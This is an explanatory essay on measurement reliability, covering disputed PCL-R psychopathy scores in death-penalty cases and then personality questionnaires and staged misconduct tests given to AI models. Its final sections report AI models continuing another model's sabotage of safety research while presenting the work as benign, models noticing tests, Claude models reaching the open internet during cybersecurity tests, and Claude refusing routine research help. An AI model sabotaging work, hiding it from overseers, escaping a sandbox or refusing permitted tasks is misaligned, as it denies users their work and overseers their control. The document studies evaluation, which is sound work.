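In the 29 American cases, prosecution experts gave scores of 30 or more nearly half the time, and defence experts did so less than a tenth of the time. In 14 of the 23 Texas cases (61%), the state's expert gave a score more than 6 points higher than the defence's expert did. DeMatteo and colleagues wrote that gaps this large should arise by chance in fewer than 5% of cases. That figure is too low because both scores contain error. If each score has a standard error of measurement of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and about 16% of pairs should differ by more than 6 points, which is still far below the 61% observed.

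Agreement was also poor in Belgium, where prison and hospital staff had no opposing clients, so opposing experts cannot be the whole explanation. Differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variance in PCL-R scores among 558 offenders whom Texas considered for commitment, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Training seems to help, since Olver and colleagues point out that the share was 20% among evaluators who had taken a formal course.

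Training does not solve the problem, though. John Edens, a psychologist whom Jones's lawyers asked for an affidavit, described a 2017 study of 280 people who had just finished the training programme run by Hare's own group and then scored practice cases. Hare and his co-authors concluded that the trainees' scores "did not meet the standard recommended for criminal cases", and agreement was worst on personality items such as lack of remorse. Edens added that these items predict future crime less well than a person's record does, but seem to influence jurors more.

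DeMatteo and colleagues conclude that agreement between raters is a property of the scores obtained in a particular setting, not of the test itself. If a developer reports close agreement between model judges on its own research prompts, that figure is equivalent to the one in the test's manual. The developer would need a separate figure for disputed conversations with real customers.

### The effect of who pays the evaluator

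Field studies cannot show that working for one side changes an expert's scores, because lawyers may hire experts whose scores already suit them. Cases in which the experts agree may also settle early and never enter the research.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) dealt with this by assigning experts to sides at random. The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexual offenders. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of case files. Weeks later, each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to lead either a public defender service or a specialised prosecution unit. The lawyer asked the expert to score offenders on the PCL-R and on the Static-99R, a more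 mechanical measure of the risk of reoffending. All 108 experts who completed the work received the same four files, which ranged from low to high risk.

On three of the four files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher PCL-R scores. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

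The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. For each file, more than 20% of the pairs differed by over twice the SEM, but chance alone would produce about 16%. The direction of the large gaps is better evidence that more than random error was involved. The prosecution expert gave the higher score in most of them, whereas random errors would go either way equally often.

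The experts worked only from files and did not expect cross-examination, so the effect in real cases could be larger or smaller. Not every expert showed it, but a short meeting with a lawyer was enough to shift the averages. The experts did not see themselves as vulnerable. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie said that when the researchers later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most prone to this bias, public employees named private practitioners and older experts named younger ones.

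Scoring rules that leave less to judgement may reduce this bias. The effect in the experiment was weaker on the Static-99R, and a 2009 field study found a gap of 0.34 standard deviations between the two sides' scores on an earlier version of that test, against 0.78 on the PCL-R. But the same study found a gap of 0.85 on another structured tool for sexual offenders. Having courts appoint the experts may help more. Edens and colleagues found no sign of the bias in 36 Canadian cases, and suggested that the courts had probably appointed many of the experts.

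This problem is worse when AI developers assess their own models, because their evaluators have usually worked for the developer for much longer than 15 minutes.

### The dispute over death sentences

In their 2020 statement, DeMatteo and 12 other specialists wrote that the PCL-R "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious violence in prison. They focused on prison because defendants who are not sentenced to death are normally imprisoned for life, so their likely behaviour in the community hardly matters.

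Their other main argument, besides low field reliability, was that the PCL-R could not predict serious prison violence. In their view, research had gone from failing to show that it could to providing "proof of absence". They cited a 2005 meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.17 between scores on Hare's checklists and physical violence in prisons and hospitals. They also quoted Hare's manual, which states that the PCL-R assesses psychopathy and "strictly speaking, that is all it does". They added that prisoners convicted of capital murder seldom commit serious violence, which makes it harder to predict.

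Olver and colleagues, a group of 22 that included Hare, replied that the statement was selective. They argued that a correlation will be small when the outcome is rare. The 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of 0.35 if half the prisoners were violent and 0.58 if a tenth were. In a new meta-analysis of later studies, they found a *d* of 0.39 for physical aggression and 0.62 for serious violence. They also noted that purpose-built risk assessments had done no better than the PCL-R in an earlier comparison.

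The figure for serious violence is uncertain because it comes from only two studies. They covered 343 prisoners in total, and the rates of violence they reported imply that only about 20 of them had committed serious violence. The comparison with other risk assessments is a good argument against replacing the PCL-R with one of them, but it does not show that any of these tools is accurate enough to support a death sentence.

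Even if 0.62 is right, it supports much less than jurors might assume. Suppose that 3% of prisoners commit serious violence and that scores follow a bell curve in both the violent and the non-violent group. Among prisoners in the top 12% of scores, where the higher of Jones's two ratings put him, about 7% would go on to commit serious violence. That is more than double the 3% base rate, so the score would be informative and "proof of absence" is too strong. But an expert who predicted serious violence from every such score would be wrong about 93% of the time.

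Olver and colleagues pooled the field studies and found an average reliability of 0.70, with 0.65 for the United States, 0.67 for Europe and 0.83 for Canada. The individual results range from 0.33 to 0.90, so the average describes few of them well. About half of the people in the American studies come from the Texas sample of more than 550. Olver and colleagues had to infer that sample's coefficient from other statistics and warned that it might be inflated. Without that sample, the American average falls to about 0.61.

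The critics answered in *Death is different* (DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues, 2020) that these objections either misread their statement or were irrelevant to it. They also wrote that nobody could properly evaluate the new analyses without more technical detail. *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing* (Hare, Olver and colleagues, 2020) then pointed out that the evidence of poor field reliability came mainly from hearings on the commitment of sexual offenders. The critics had applied that evidence to death penalty cases despite their own warning about applying reliability figures from one setting to another. That is a fair criticism, but the lack of data from death penalty cases is surely a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the test there.

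Hare and colleagues also argued that a single outlier, the survey of 102 court cases, had lowered the Canadian average, which rises to 0.87 without it. Most of the remaining Canadian ratings come from offenders in treatment, so excluding the survey removes much of the evidence from court, the setting in dispute.

Both groups included people with some stake in the dispute. Hare receives royalties from the PCL-R, as disclosed in the reply. The critics declared no conflict of interest, though one of them, Edens, had given affidavits against the test in many capital cases, and two others had helped write a different violence risk assessment.

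They also agreed on more than their tone suggests. Olver and colleagues advised against basing any life-or-death decision on the PCL-R alone and urged extreme caution with the word "psychopath". Edens's affidavit gives a reason for that caution. In one of his experiments, 60% of mock jurors supported a death sentence when an expert described the defendant as psychopathic, compared with 38% when the expert found no mental disorder and the other facts were the same. Calling an AI model "honest" could also lead a reader to believe more than its score supports, even though the label is flattering.

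### Professional standards for choosing a test

Psychologists have their own rules about which tests belong in a legal case, and these are more specific than the *Daubert* factors. The best known come from the forensic psychologist Kirk Heilbrun, who later co-wrote the 2020 statement. In a 1992 article, he recommended that

- the test should be commercially available, with a manual, and independent experts should have reviewed it;
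- its reliability should be at least 0.80, unless the psychologist can explicitly justify using a less reliable test;
- it should be relevant to the legal question or to a psychological trait underlying it, preferably with published research to show this;
- the psychologist should give it in the standard way, in a quiet setting;
- it should suit the person and the purpose;
- where good outcome data and a formula exist, the psychologist should prefer objective tests and the formula to personal judgement;
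- the psychologist should check whether the person is exaggerating, hiding something or answering carelessly, and discount the results if so.

The PCL-R meets the 0.80 reliability threshold on the manual's figures. In the field it usually falls short, at least in the United States, where seven of the eight studies that Olver and colleagues collected found reliability below 0.80. A widely used textbook by Jum Nunnally and Ira Bernstein sets a stricter minimum of 0.90 when important decisions about a person depend on a score. A single rating of a male offender falls below 0.90 even on the manual's figures.

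Heilbrun's last recommendation is difficult to apply to a test of psychopathy, because people who lie well may persuade an interviewer to give them a lower score. Olver and colleagues cite evidence that ratings from files alone predict antisocial behaviour slightly better than ratings that include an interview. Testers of AI models have a similar difficulty when a model detects that it is being tested.

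The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies last revised in 2014, set no minimum reliability coefficient, but they call for greater precision as the consequences of a decision grow. They also call for evidence that scorers agree when scoring involves judgement, and for the standard error near the cutoff when a test has one. They treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score. On this view, researchers can establish that PCL-R scores support a certain conclusion about certain people, but not that the PCL-R is valid in general. Similarly, an AI company that called an honesty benchmark "validated" would need to specify the interpretation and use it had been validated for.

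The American Psychological Association's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology*, adopted in 2011, deal more with the evaluator's conduct. They ask psychologists to be impartial, to avoid fees that depend on the outcome, to use tests supported by evidence for the relevant population and purpose, and to disclose the limits of their conclusions. The guidelines are aspirational and cannot be enforced. The experts Murrie studied belonged to professions that already expected impartiality, and many probably believed they were impartial.

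### What admission by a court shows

Courts could enforce such standards by refusing to admit weak tests, but they seldom do. Neal, Slobogin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, reviewed 22 surveys of forensic practitioners and found 364 tests and other tools that psychologists reported using in legal cases. Researchers had tested about 90% of these in some way. About 67% were generally accepted in the field, and about 40% had generally favourable technical reviews in standard reference works.

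According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Psychological Assessment in Legal Contexts*, Neal and colleagues had information about acceptance for only about half of the 364 tools, and the 67% is a share of that half. They could therefore confirm general acceptance for only about a third of all the tools. A tool's acceptance was only weakly linked to its technical quality.

They then looked for 30 of the tools in court decisions from 2016 to 2018 and found 372 cases. Lawyers challenged the evidence in 19 of them, or 5.1%, and succeeded in 6. That is about a third, but with so few challenges the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Nobody challenged the three tools that had the poorest reviews and lacked general acceptance, which suggests that challenges were not rare simply because lawyers had little to object to.

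Trial judges who rejected a challenge often did so because they thought the jury should weigh the tool's quality, and appeals courts tended to defer to them, according to *Study Finds Courts Failing to Filter out 'Junk Science'* (2020), from SADO, Michigan's public defender office for appeals. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was aimed at judges' habit of leaving this question to the jury, so they may have become stricter since.

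The Supreme Court took a similar approach to predictions of violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), another Texas death penalty case. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of dangerousness were wrong about two times out of three. The Court allowed such testimony anyway, trusting cross-examination and opposing experts to expose its faults.

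Judges sometimes exclude psychopathy ratings for reasons other than poor measurement. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred an expert from telling a sentencing jury that Gary Sampson, who had pleaded guilty to two fatal carjackings, was a psychopath. One of the judge's reasons, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable test, was that jurors would be tempted to treat the diagnosis as proof of future danger, a subject on which the expert was not allowed to testify.

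The PCL-R is far from the worst test that courts admit. Hare and colleagues note that Neal's team listed it as one of only six forensic tools that were both generally accepted and favourably reviewed, yet Jones received scores of 31 and 9.5 on it. Admission by a court is weak evidence of a test's quality, and often means only that the other side's lawyer did not object. If a court admitted an AI company's honesty evaluation, the company could truthfully say so in a later filing, but a regulator or buyer should still ask how well independent evaluators agree when they score the same model.

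## Personality and value questionnaires given to AI models

Anyone can give an AI model a questionnaire and score it in a few minutes, whereas a psychopathy rating requires a trained evaluator. Researchers have given models many of the tests that psychologists use to ask people about their personality, values and prejudices. Most of these tests are self-reports, in which respondents rate how well a statement such as "I have a vivid imagination" describes them. The scores can look very reliable, and a company might be tempted to quote them as evidence of its model's character.

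### How a model takes a human test

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is typical. It contains 40 short descriptions of people, and the respondent rates each from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). The answers produce scores for ten values, including security, power and benevolence, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. To give the test to a model, researchers

1. choose a version of the model and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words;
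2. write an instruction that explains the task, the scale and the format of the answer;
3. send the descriptions, either all together or each in a new conversation;
4. extract the numbers from the replies with a program, and log them with the model version and run number;
5. calculate the scores as they would for a person;
6. repeat the procedure, preferably with other wordings and orders.

Small choices in this procedure can affect the result. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), the researchers told the models how an AI should apply the items to itself and asked them to answer according to stable tendencies. The scores therefore depend partly on the researchers' idea of how a model should read a test about human life. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) added strict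 instructions to answer, because models often refuse to comment on sensitive statements. These instructions make the test easier to score, but the scores then leave out refusals, which are also a behaviour.

If all the items go into one conversation, the model can fit its later answers to its earlier ones. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that unusually high agreement between items may mean only that the model has produced a consistent story about itself. Asking each item in a new conversation avoids this.

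### What a retest means for a model

Psychologists test someone twice, a few weeks apart, to find out whether the score lasts. If a model starts each conversation afresh, two runs on the same day show only the variation caused by the random seed, because the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers) stay the same until the developer changes them. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, deliberately avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for its repeated runs. Lin keeps the term but explains that repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary, whereas psychologists use retests to see how long a trait lasts.

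A retest some weeks later can also reveal an unannounced update to the model, which Lin considers the greatest threat to reproducing a result. Researchers can request a specific version through the provider's programming interface and record the date, but they usually can't inspect what the provider is running. They also need to check their own software, because some programs save a model's answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. This would produce a perfect retest score without running the model again.

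Many researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but identical prompts can still produce different answers. This is because computers round the numbers they calculate with, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps four significant figures adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and if it then adds another 0.4, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A model performs an enormous number of additions, and their order can change with the hardware or with the number of other requests the provider is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

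Sampling a model at temperature zero can make a weak tendency look firm. If a model assigns a 51% probability to answer A and 49% to answer B, it will choose A nearly every time at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, two runs would agree only about half the time (0.51² + 0.49² ≈ 0.50).

With random sampling, repeatability varies widely between models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had each model answer a survey 20 times as each of the same 30 imaginary respondents. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of 31 models scored at least 0.78, the figure published for real people. But this coefficient depends on how much the respondents differ from one another, and the researchers created those differences by assigning the characters. It therefore measures how consistently a model plays 30 assigned characters, and a company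 could not use it to show that the model has stable dispositions of its own.

### Repeating a prompt and changing it

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero. On each question, the model had to choose between two values, two kinds of evidence or two kinds of source. Lee presented all 45 possible pairs of ten values in seven professional fields, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines. Each of these 2,835 conditions had five versions, for a total of 14,175 questions about values for each model. Lee then repeated some of the questions, reportedly after three to four weeks. The models made the same choice on 91.7% to 98.6% of the repeated questions about values, but gave the same answer to all five versions in only 57.4% to 69.2% of conditions.

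These figures exaggerate the gap, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. When five two-way answers are not unanimous, they split either 4–1, so that 6 of the 10 pairs agree, or 3–2, so that 4 of the 10 agree. Any two versions therefore agreed between about 74% and 88% of the time. This range is a fairer comparison with the retest figure, and it is still clearly lower.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in 100% of cases, and treats this as evidence of genuine preferences. But with five answers and two options, at least three must always agree, even if each answer is chosen by coin toss.

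The study has other weaknesses. Its prompts told each model to invent a dilemma that fitted the conditions and then choose, so the five versions could be different stories rather than rewordings of one. Lee reports collecting data from 16 March to 10 April 2026 but first ran two of the models on 9 and 10 April, which leaves no time for their retest. Lee also runs the organisation that offers these evaluations. It has not released the scenarios or scoring methods, so an opposing expert could not repeat the test.

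Huang, Qin and colleagues varied the wording more directly in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). They gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire in five wordings, and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one request, a separated mother is upset that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without consulting her. The four options, each written to express a different value, include insisting on her position as a parent and proposing a meeting with the father.

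The researchers measured prompt sensitivity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across wordings as a percentage of the average score. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. It was 1.8% when the instructions named a value and asked the model to pick the matching action, and 1.7% when they asked the model to act as someone who held the value.

Huang and colleagues conclude that scenario decisions are far more stable than self-reports. The direction is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. A scenario score averages thousands of answers, so individual changes can cancel out, while each questionnaire score uses only a few statements. Picking the action that matches a named value is an ability, so the 1.8% has little to do with the model's own tendencies. Some of the wordings also changed the meaning. One asked about the model's "reasoning patterns"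 and another about its "personal feelings or subjective experiences", and a model could reasonably answer those differently.

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established scales of sexism, racism and morality, then varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answers. When they rephrased the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 people who took both versions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, close to the one in six expected from random answers on a six-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale. Both are small models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but the results show that a change of format can badly disrupt a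 test.

A model's personality scores can also depend on the situation it is told it is in. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality test to four models and two agent systems, which surround a model with software for planning and using tools. Five repeats under neutral conditions produced nearly the same scores. The researchers then gave the model a situation, such as being in a bar or having lost its job. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had divorced, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on a test with a maximum of 60.

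The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so these shifts may be competent role-play. The results for the agent systems are more troubling. AutoGen, running on GPT-4o-mini, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several locations, while GPT-4o-mini alone typically scored about 2 points lower. A developer's score for a model may therefore not apply to a product that another company builds on it.

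In all these studies, a retest coefficient from a single prompt would have left out the larger source of error. A company could truthfully report 98% agreement and still mislead a regulator about how the model would answer a differently worded question.

### Whether the score belongs to the prompt or the model

Lin argues that if trivial changes to a prompt substantially alter the results, the test is measuring features of the prompt. Contreras (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about ways chatbots are known to differ, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested warnings. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Yet the models' rankings on direct statements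 were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, however, because all 25 models received the same prompts and the differences between them persisted from run to run. Huang and colleagues also gave their questionnaire in Chinese, and each model's scores for the ten values correlated with its English scores at 0.95 or higher. This is good evidence that the pattern of scores holds in both languages, but weaker evidence of individual character, because nearly all the models favoured the same values. A score seems to depend on both the model and the format, so a ranking obtained with one format may disappear in another.

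Another response is to average over many wordings. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, a tool for running such tests, argue that a model may give ten different answers to ten versions of a question, but that their average and spread reveal "a psychological center of gravity". *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) supports the statistical part of this claim. In its tests, 50 models received three statements twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched only 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. For 35 other statements that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915.

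Averaging a model's answers across different wordings produces a repeatable score, but as with repeated IQ tests, it removes only the errors that differ from one item to the next. If training has taught a model to describe itself favourably, every wording will probably produce a favourable answer, and the average will be favourable too. The score also depends on which wordings are included, and nobody has defined the full set that testers should sample from. If direct statements and scenarios rank models differently, averaging them produces a third ranking, and there is no obvious reason to think it is the right one.

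An average can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. In Lee's data, Grok 4.1 Fast chose power over competing values on 42.8% of all questions but 65.9% of those about defence. A defence ministry would want the second figure. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos themselves think the range of a model's answers is more informative than any single score.

### Measuring traits inside the network

Some researchers try to avoid the model's answers by using its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure extraversion, for example, in the following way. They prompt the model to behave in an extraverted way and then in an introverted way, and average its activations in each case. The line between the two averages represents the trait. They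 then use a neutral prompt and calculate how far along the line its activations fall, as a weight *w* from 0 (introverted) to 1 (extraverted). A model judge scores the extraverted and introverted answers from 0 to 100, and the final score is

score = low + *w* × (high − low)

where "low" and "high" are the judge's average scores for the two kinds of answer. If these are 10 and 90, and *w* is 0.4, the model scores 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

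The table gives some of the results, as averages and standard deviations across ten sets of questions.

| Trait and model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open answers with a model judge | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness, Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
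| Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation scores are the steadiest, although for agreeableness they are barely steadier than the judge's. But scores for the same trait differ between methods. Llama's neuroticism score, for example, ranges from 12 to 42, and a small standard deviation does not show which figure is right. Ma and colleagues did not compare their scores with behaviour in realistic tasks.

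The method also depends partly on prompts, because it uses prompted role-play to set both ends of the scale and a model judge to score them. Averaging over many responses and limiting *w* to the range from 0 to 1 make the result steadier even if the line represents the trait poorly. The researchers tested three small open models. An outside evaluator would need the developer's permission to see a closed model's activations.

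Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, found that extra training made models' questionnaire scores steadier but no more accurate. The training used essays by people with known personality profiles, and it made the models' answers 15% to 33% less variable. The researchers then tried to give the models each of the 32 profiles that result from scoring five traits as high or low. No model with the extra training matched more than 2 of the 32, while guessing would match 1 on average. The best result, 3 of 32, came from a model without the extra training.

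### Stated values and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable descriptions of their own personalities did not consistently predict how the models behaved in later tasks. If that is generally true, a company that reports its model's self-descriptions tells an investor or regulator little about how the model will act.

Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on their scales with the models' behaviour on tasks that people might give them. They compared sexism scores with stereotyped language in reference letters, racism scores with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to black and white users, and morality scores with advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations were weak or negative. For sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, but it emphasised qualities such as warmth in letters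 for women. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each scale, so other tasks might give different results.

Contreras used questionnaire items designed for chatbots to address the possible objection that human tests ask about the wrong things. The study also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three model judges rated all of the answers on the same five traits that the questionnaire measured, and 151 people rated a sample. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Noise in the human ratings limited the highest possible correlation to between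 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so it can't account for a figure as low as 0.09.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. On responsiveness, which covers being adaptable and engaging, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The evidence for that difference is modest because it comes from 25 models and one uncorrected test. Still, it suggests that a company checking its model's self-description only against AI judges could find support that human raters would not give.

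Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found conditions in which self-reports predict behaviour better. Broad personality items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" predict particular actions poorly even in people, so the researchers also used items about the exact behaviour being tested, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. When 11 models answered these specific items and then did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and honesty. That is about as high as in studies of people, whereas the broad items predicted almost nothing.

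When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, however, the model's answers about itself are still in its context during the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the two in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias and for honesty, which they measured through the confidence that models reported in their answers. Separate conversations better reflect ordinary use, because customers do not start by giving the model a questionnaire.

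A model's questionnaire answers can reliably predict its behavior but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Under the original conditions, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias correlated with more stereotyped answers (−0.59). For honesty, the average correlation was 0.67, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was −0.73, so a developer could not assume that a link found in other models held for its own.

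Self-reports contain some information. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described how they typically behaved in 23 respects during everyday tasks, and their descriptions matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the information may not be specific to the model giving it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Their predictions were no more accurate than their answers about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. Asking in the first person also made the reports more flattering, because models understated harmful behaviour.

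People don't always act on their stated values either. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between questionnaire scores and choices in the scenarios for their 47 human participants, and 0.32 for the models. With only ten values to compare, these figures are too imprecise to show that models follow their stated values less closely than people do. They suggest that a questionnaire would be weak evidence of conduct for both people and models.

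### Whether a human scale keeps its meaning

A questionnaire validated on people is not automatically valid for a model. Before comparing their scores, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same level of the trait in both groups. Conscientiousness in a person involves effort and self-discipline, but Lin suggests that in a model it might mean organised answers and close attention to instructions. Those qualities may be worth measuring, but if Lin is right, a model and a person who both score 45 would not be equally conscientious.

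To test for invariance, researchers first check whether the items fall into the same groups for models as for humans. Scales designed for humans often fail this check. Lin cites work that found models' answers clustered mainly by whether an item counted for or against a trait, rather than by the trait itself, and another study in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. A habit of agreeing with statements could produce either result.

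In Jung and colleagues' study, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as happens in people, with a correlation of 0.47. Yet neither score predicted behaviour in the expected direction. Models learn from text in which these opinions often occur together, so they could reproduce the link between the opinions without the behaviour that goes with them in people.

Here too, there is no obvious population of models. A model could count as one individual or, since it can play many characters, as a whole population. Researchers who create a sample by assigning characters may get results that depend on the characters they choose. Comparing models with human norms is also difficult. In Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Scored against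 human norms, all ten models would have much the same profile, and a buyer would learn almost nothing about how they differ.

Lin recommends naming a score after the behaviour the test measured, for example "response-organization tendency", and using the word for a human trait only when researchers have shown that the human and model measurements are equivalent. A model that agrees with 40 statements about the importance of telling the truth would then get a high score for agreeing with those statements, and testers would still have to find out whether it was honest.

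## Staged tests of misconduct by AI models

Testers can give a model a task, leave it an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. Such a test comes closer to what a regulator or buyer wants to know than any questionnaire that asks the model how it behaves. The result is usually a rate, such as misconduct in 2% of runs. That rate depends on how the testers built the situation, how often they ran it and who judged the transcripts.

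### How a staged test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published one of the fullest examples. It tests whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage AI safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a UK AISI post from November 2025, says a model might do so if it had learned to preserve its own abilities or those of its successors.

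The test builds on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The testers write a scenario. In one, the model must produce training data that will make another model less inclined to preserve itself.
2. A second AI model, the evaluator, simulates the surroundings. It writes the user's messages and the results that appear when the tested model uses a tool, for example to open a file.
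3. The tested model works through the task, with chances to do it badly on purpose.
4. A model judge reads the transcript, with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario.
5. People review transcripts that the judge has flagged.

The testers measure the share of runs with confirmed sabotage. Each scenario combines four factors: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model works alone or with a user. The testers change one factor at a time to see which ones affect behaviour.

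The evaluator can also rewind the conversation and try again, which it often does when the model refuses or says it may be in a test. A single run can have several branches with different outcomes. Souly and colleagues count how often an outcome occurs in the last branch, in any branch, and on average across all branches. These methods can give quite different rates for the same transcripts, so a company that quotes a rate should say which method it used.

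The case study covered OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found that the judge was wrong every time. The two newer Claude models often refused the work openly, which the testers counted separately. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the institute's staff with their research, once when asked only to format descriptions of the test scenarios.

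In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on a larger version of the test, with 297 scenarios and four later Claude models, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. In a new part of the test, the model took over a task in which another model had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

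UK AISI considers the continuation results less direct evidence, because a model may never take over such a task in practice. Still, a company could truthfully report either 0% or 7% for Mythos Preview, depending on where the scenario began.

### What a zero result allows

The limit of about 0.3% given earlier for 1,000 clean conversations comes from a short calculation. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

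(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 297 scenarios run once each, the limit would be about 1%.

The true rate may be far below these upper limits, but even 0.3% would be a lot of misconduct in a widely used product. In September 2026, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for more cases like four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Misconduct at a rate of 0.3% would have appeared in about 27,600 of those transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A company would need about 3 million independent runs without misconduct to show by testing alone that a rate is below one in a million.

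Staged tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave. If only one real conversation in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity, a limit of 0.3% on the rate of misbehavior in the tests becomes a limit of 3 per million real conversations. A company could fairly make that argument, but it would need evidence of how common such opportunities are.

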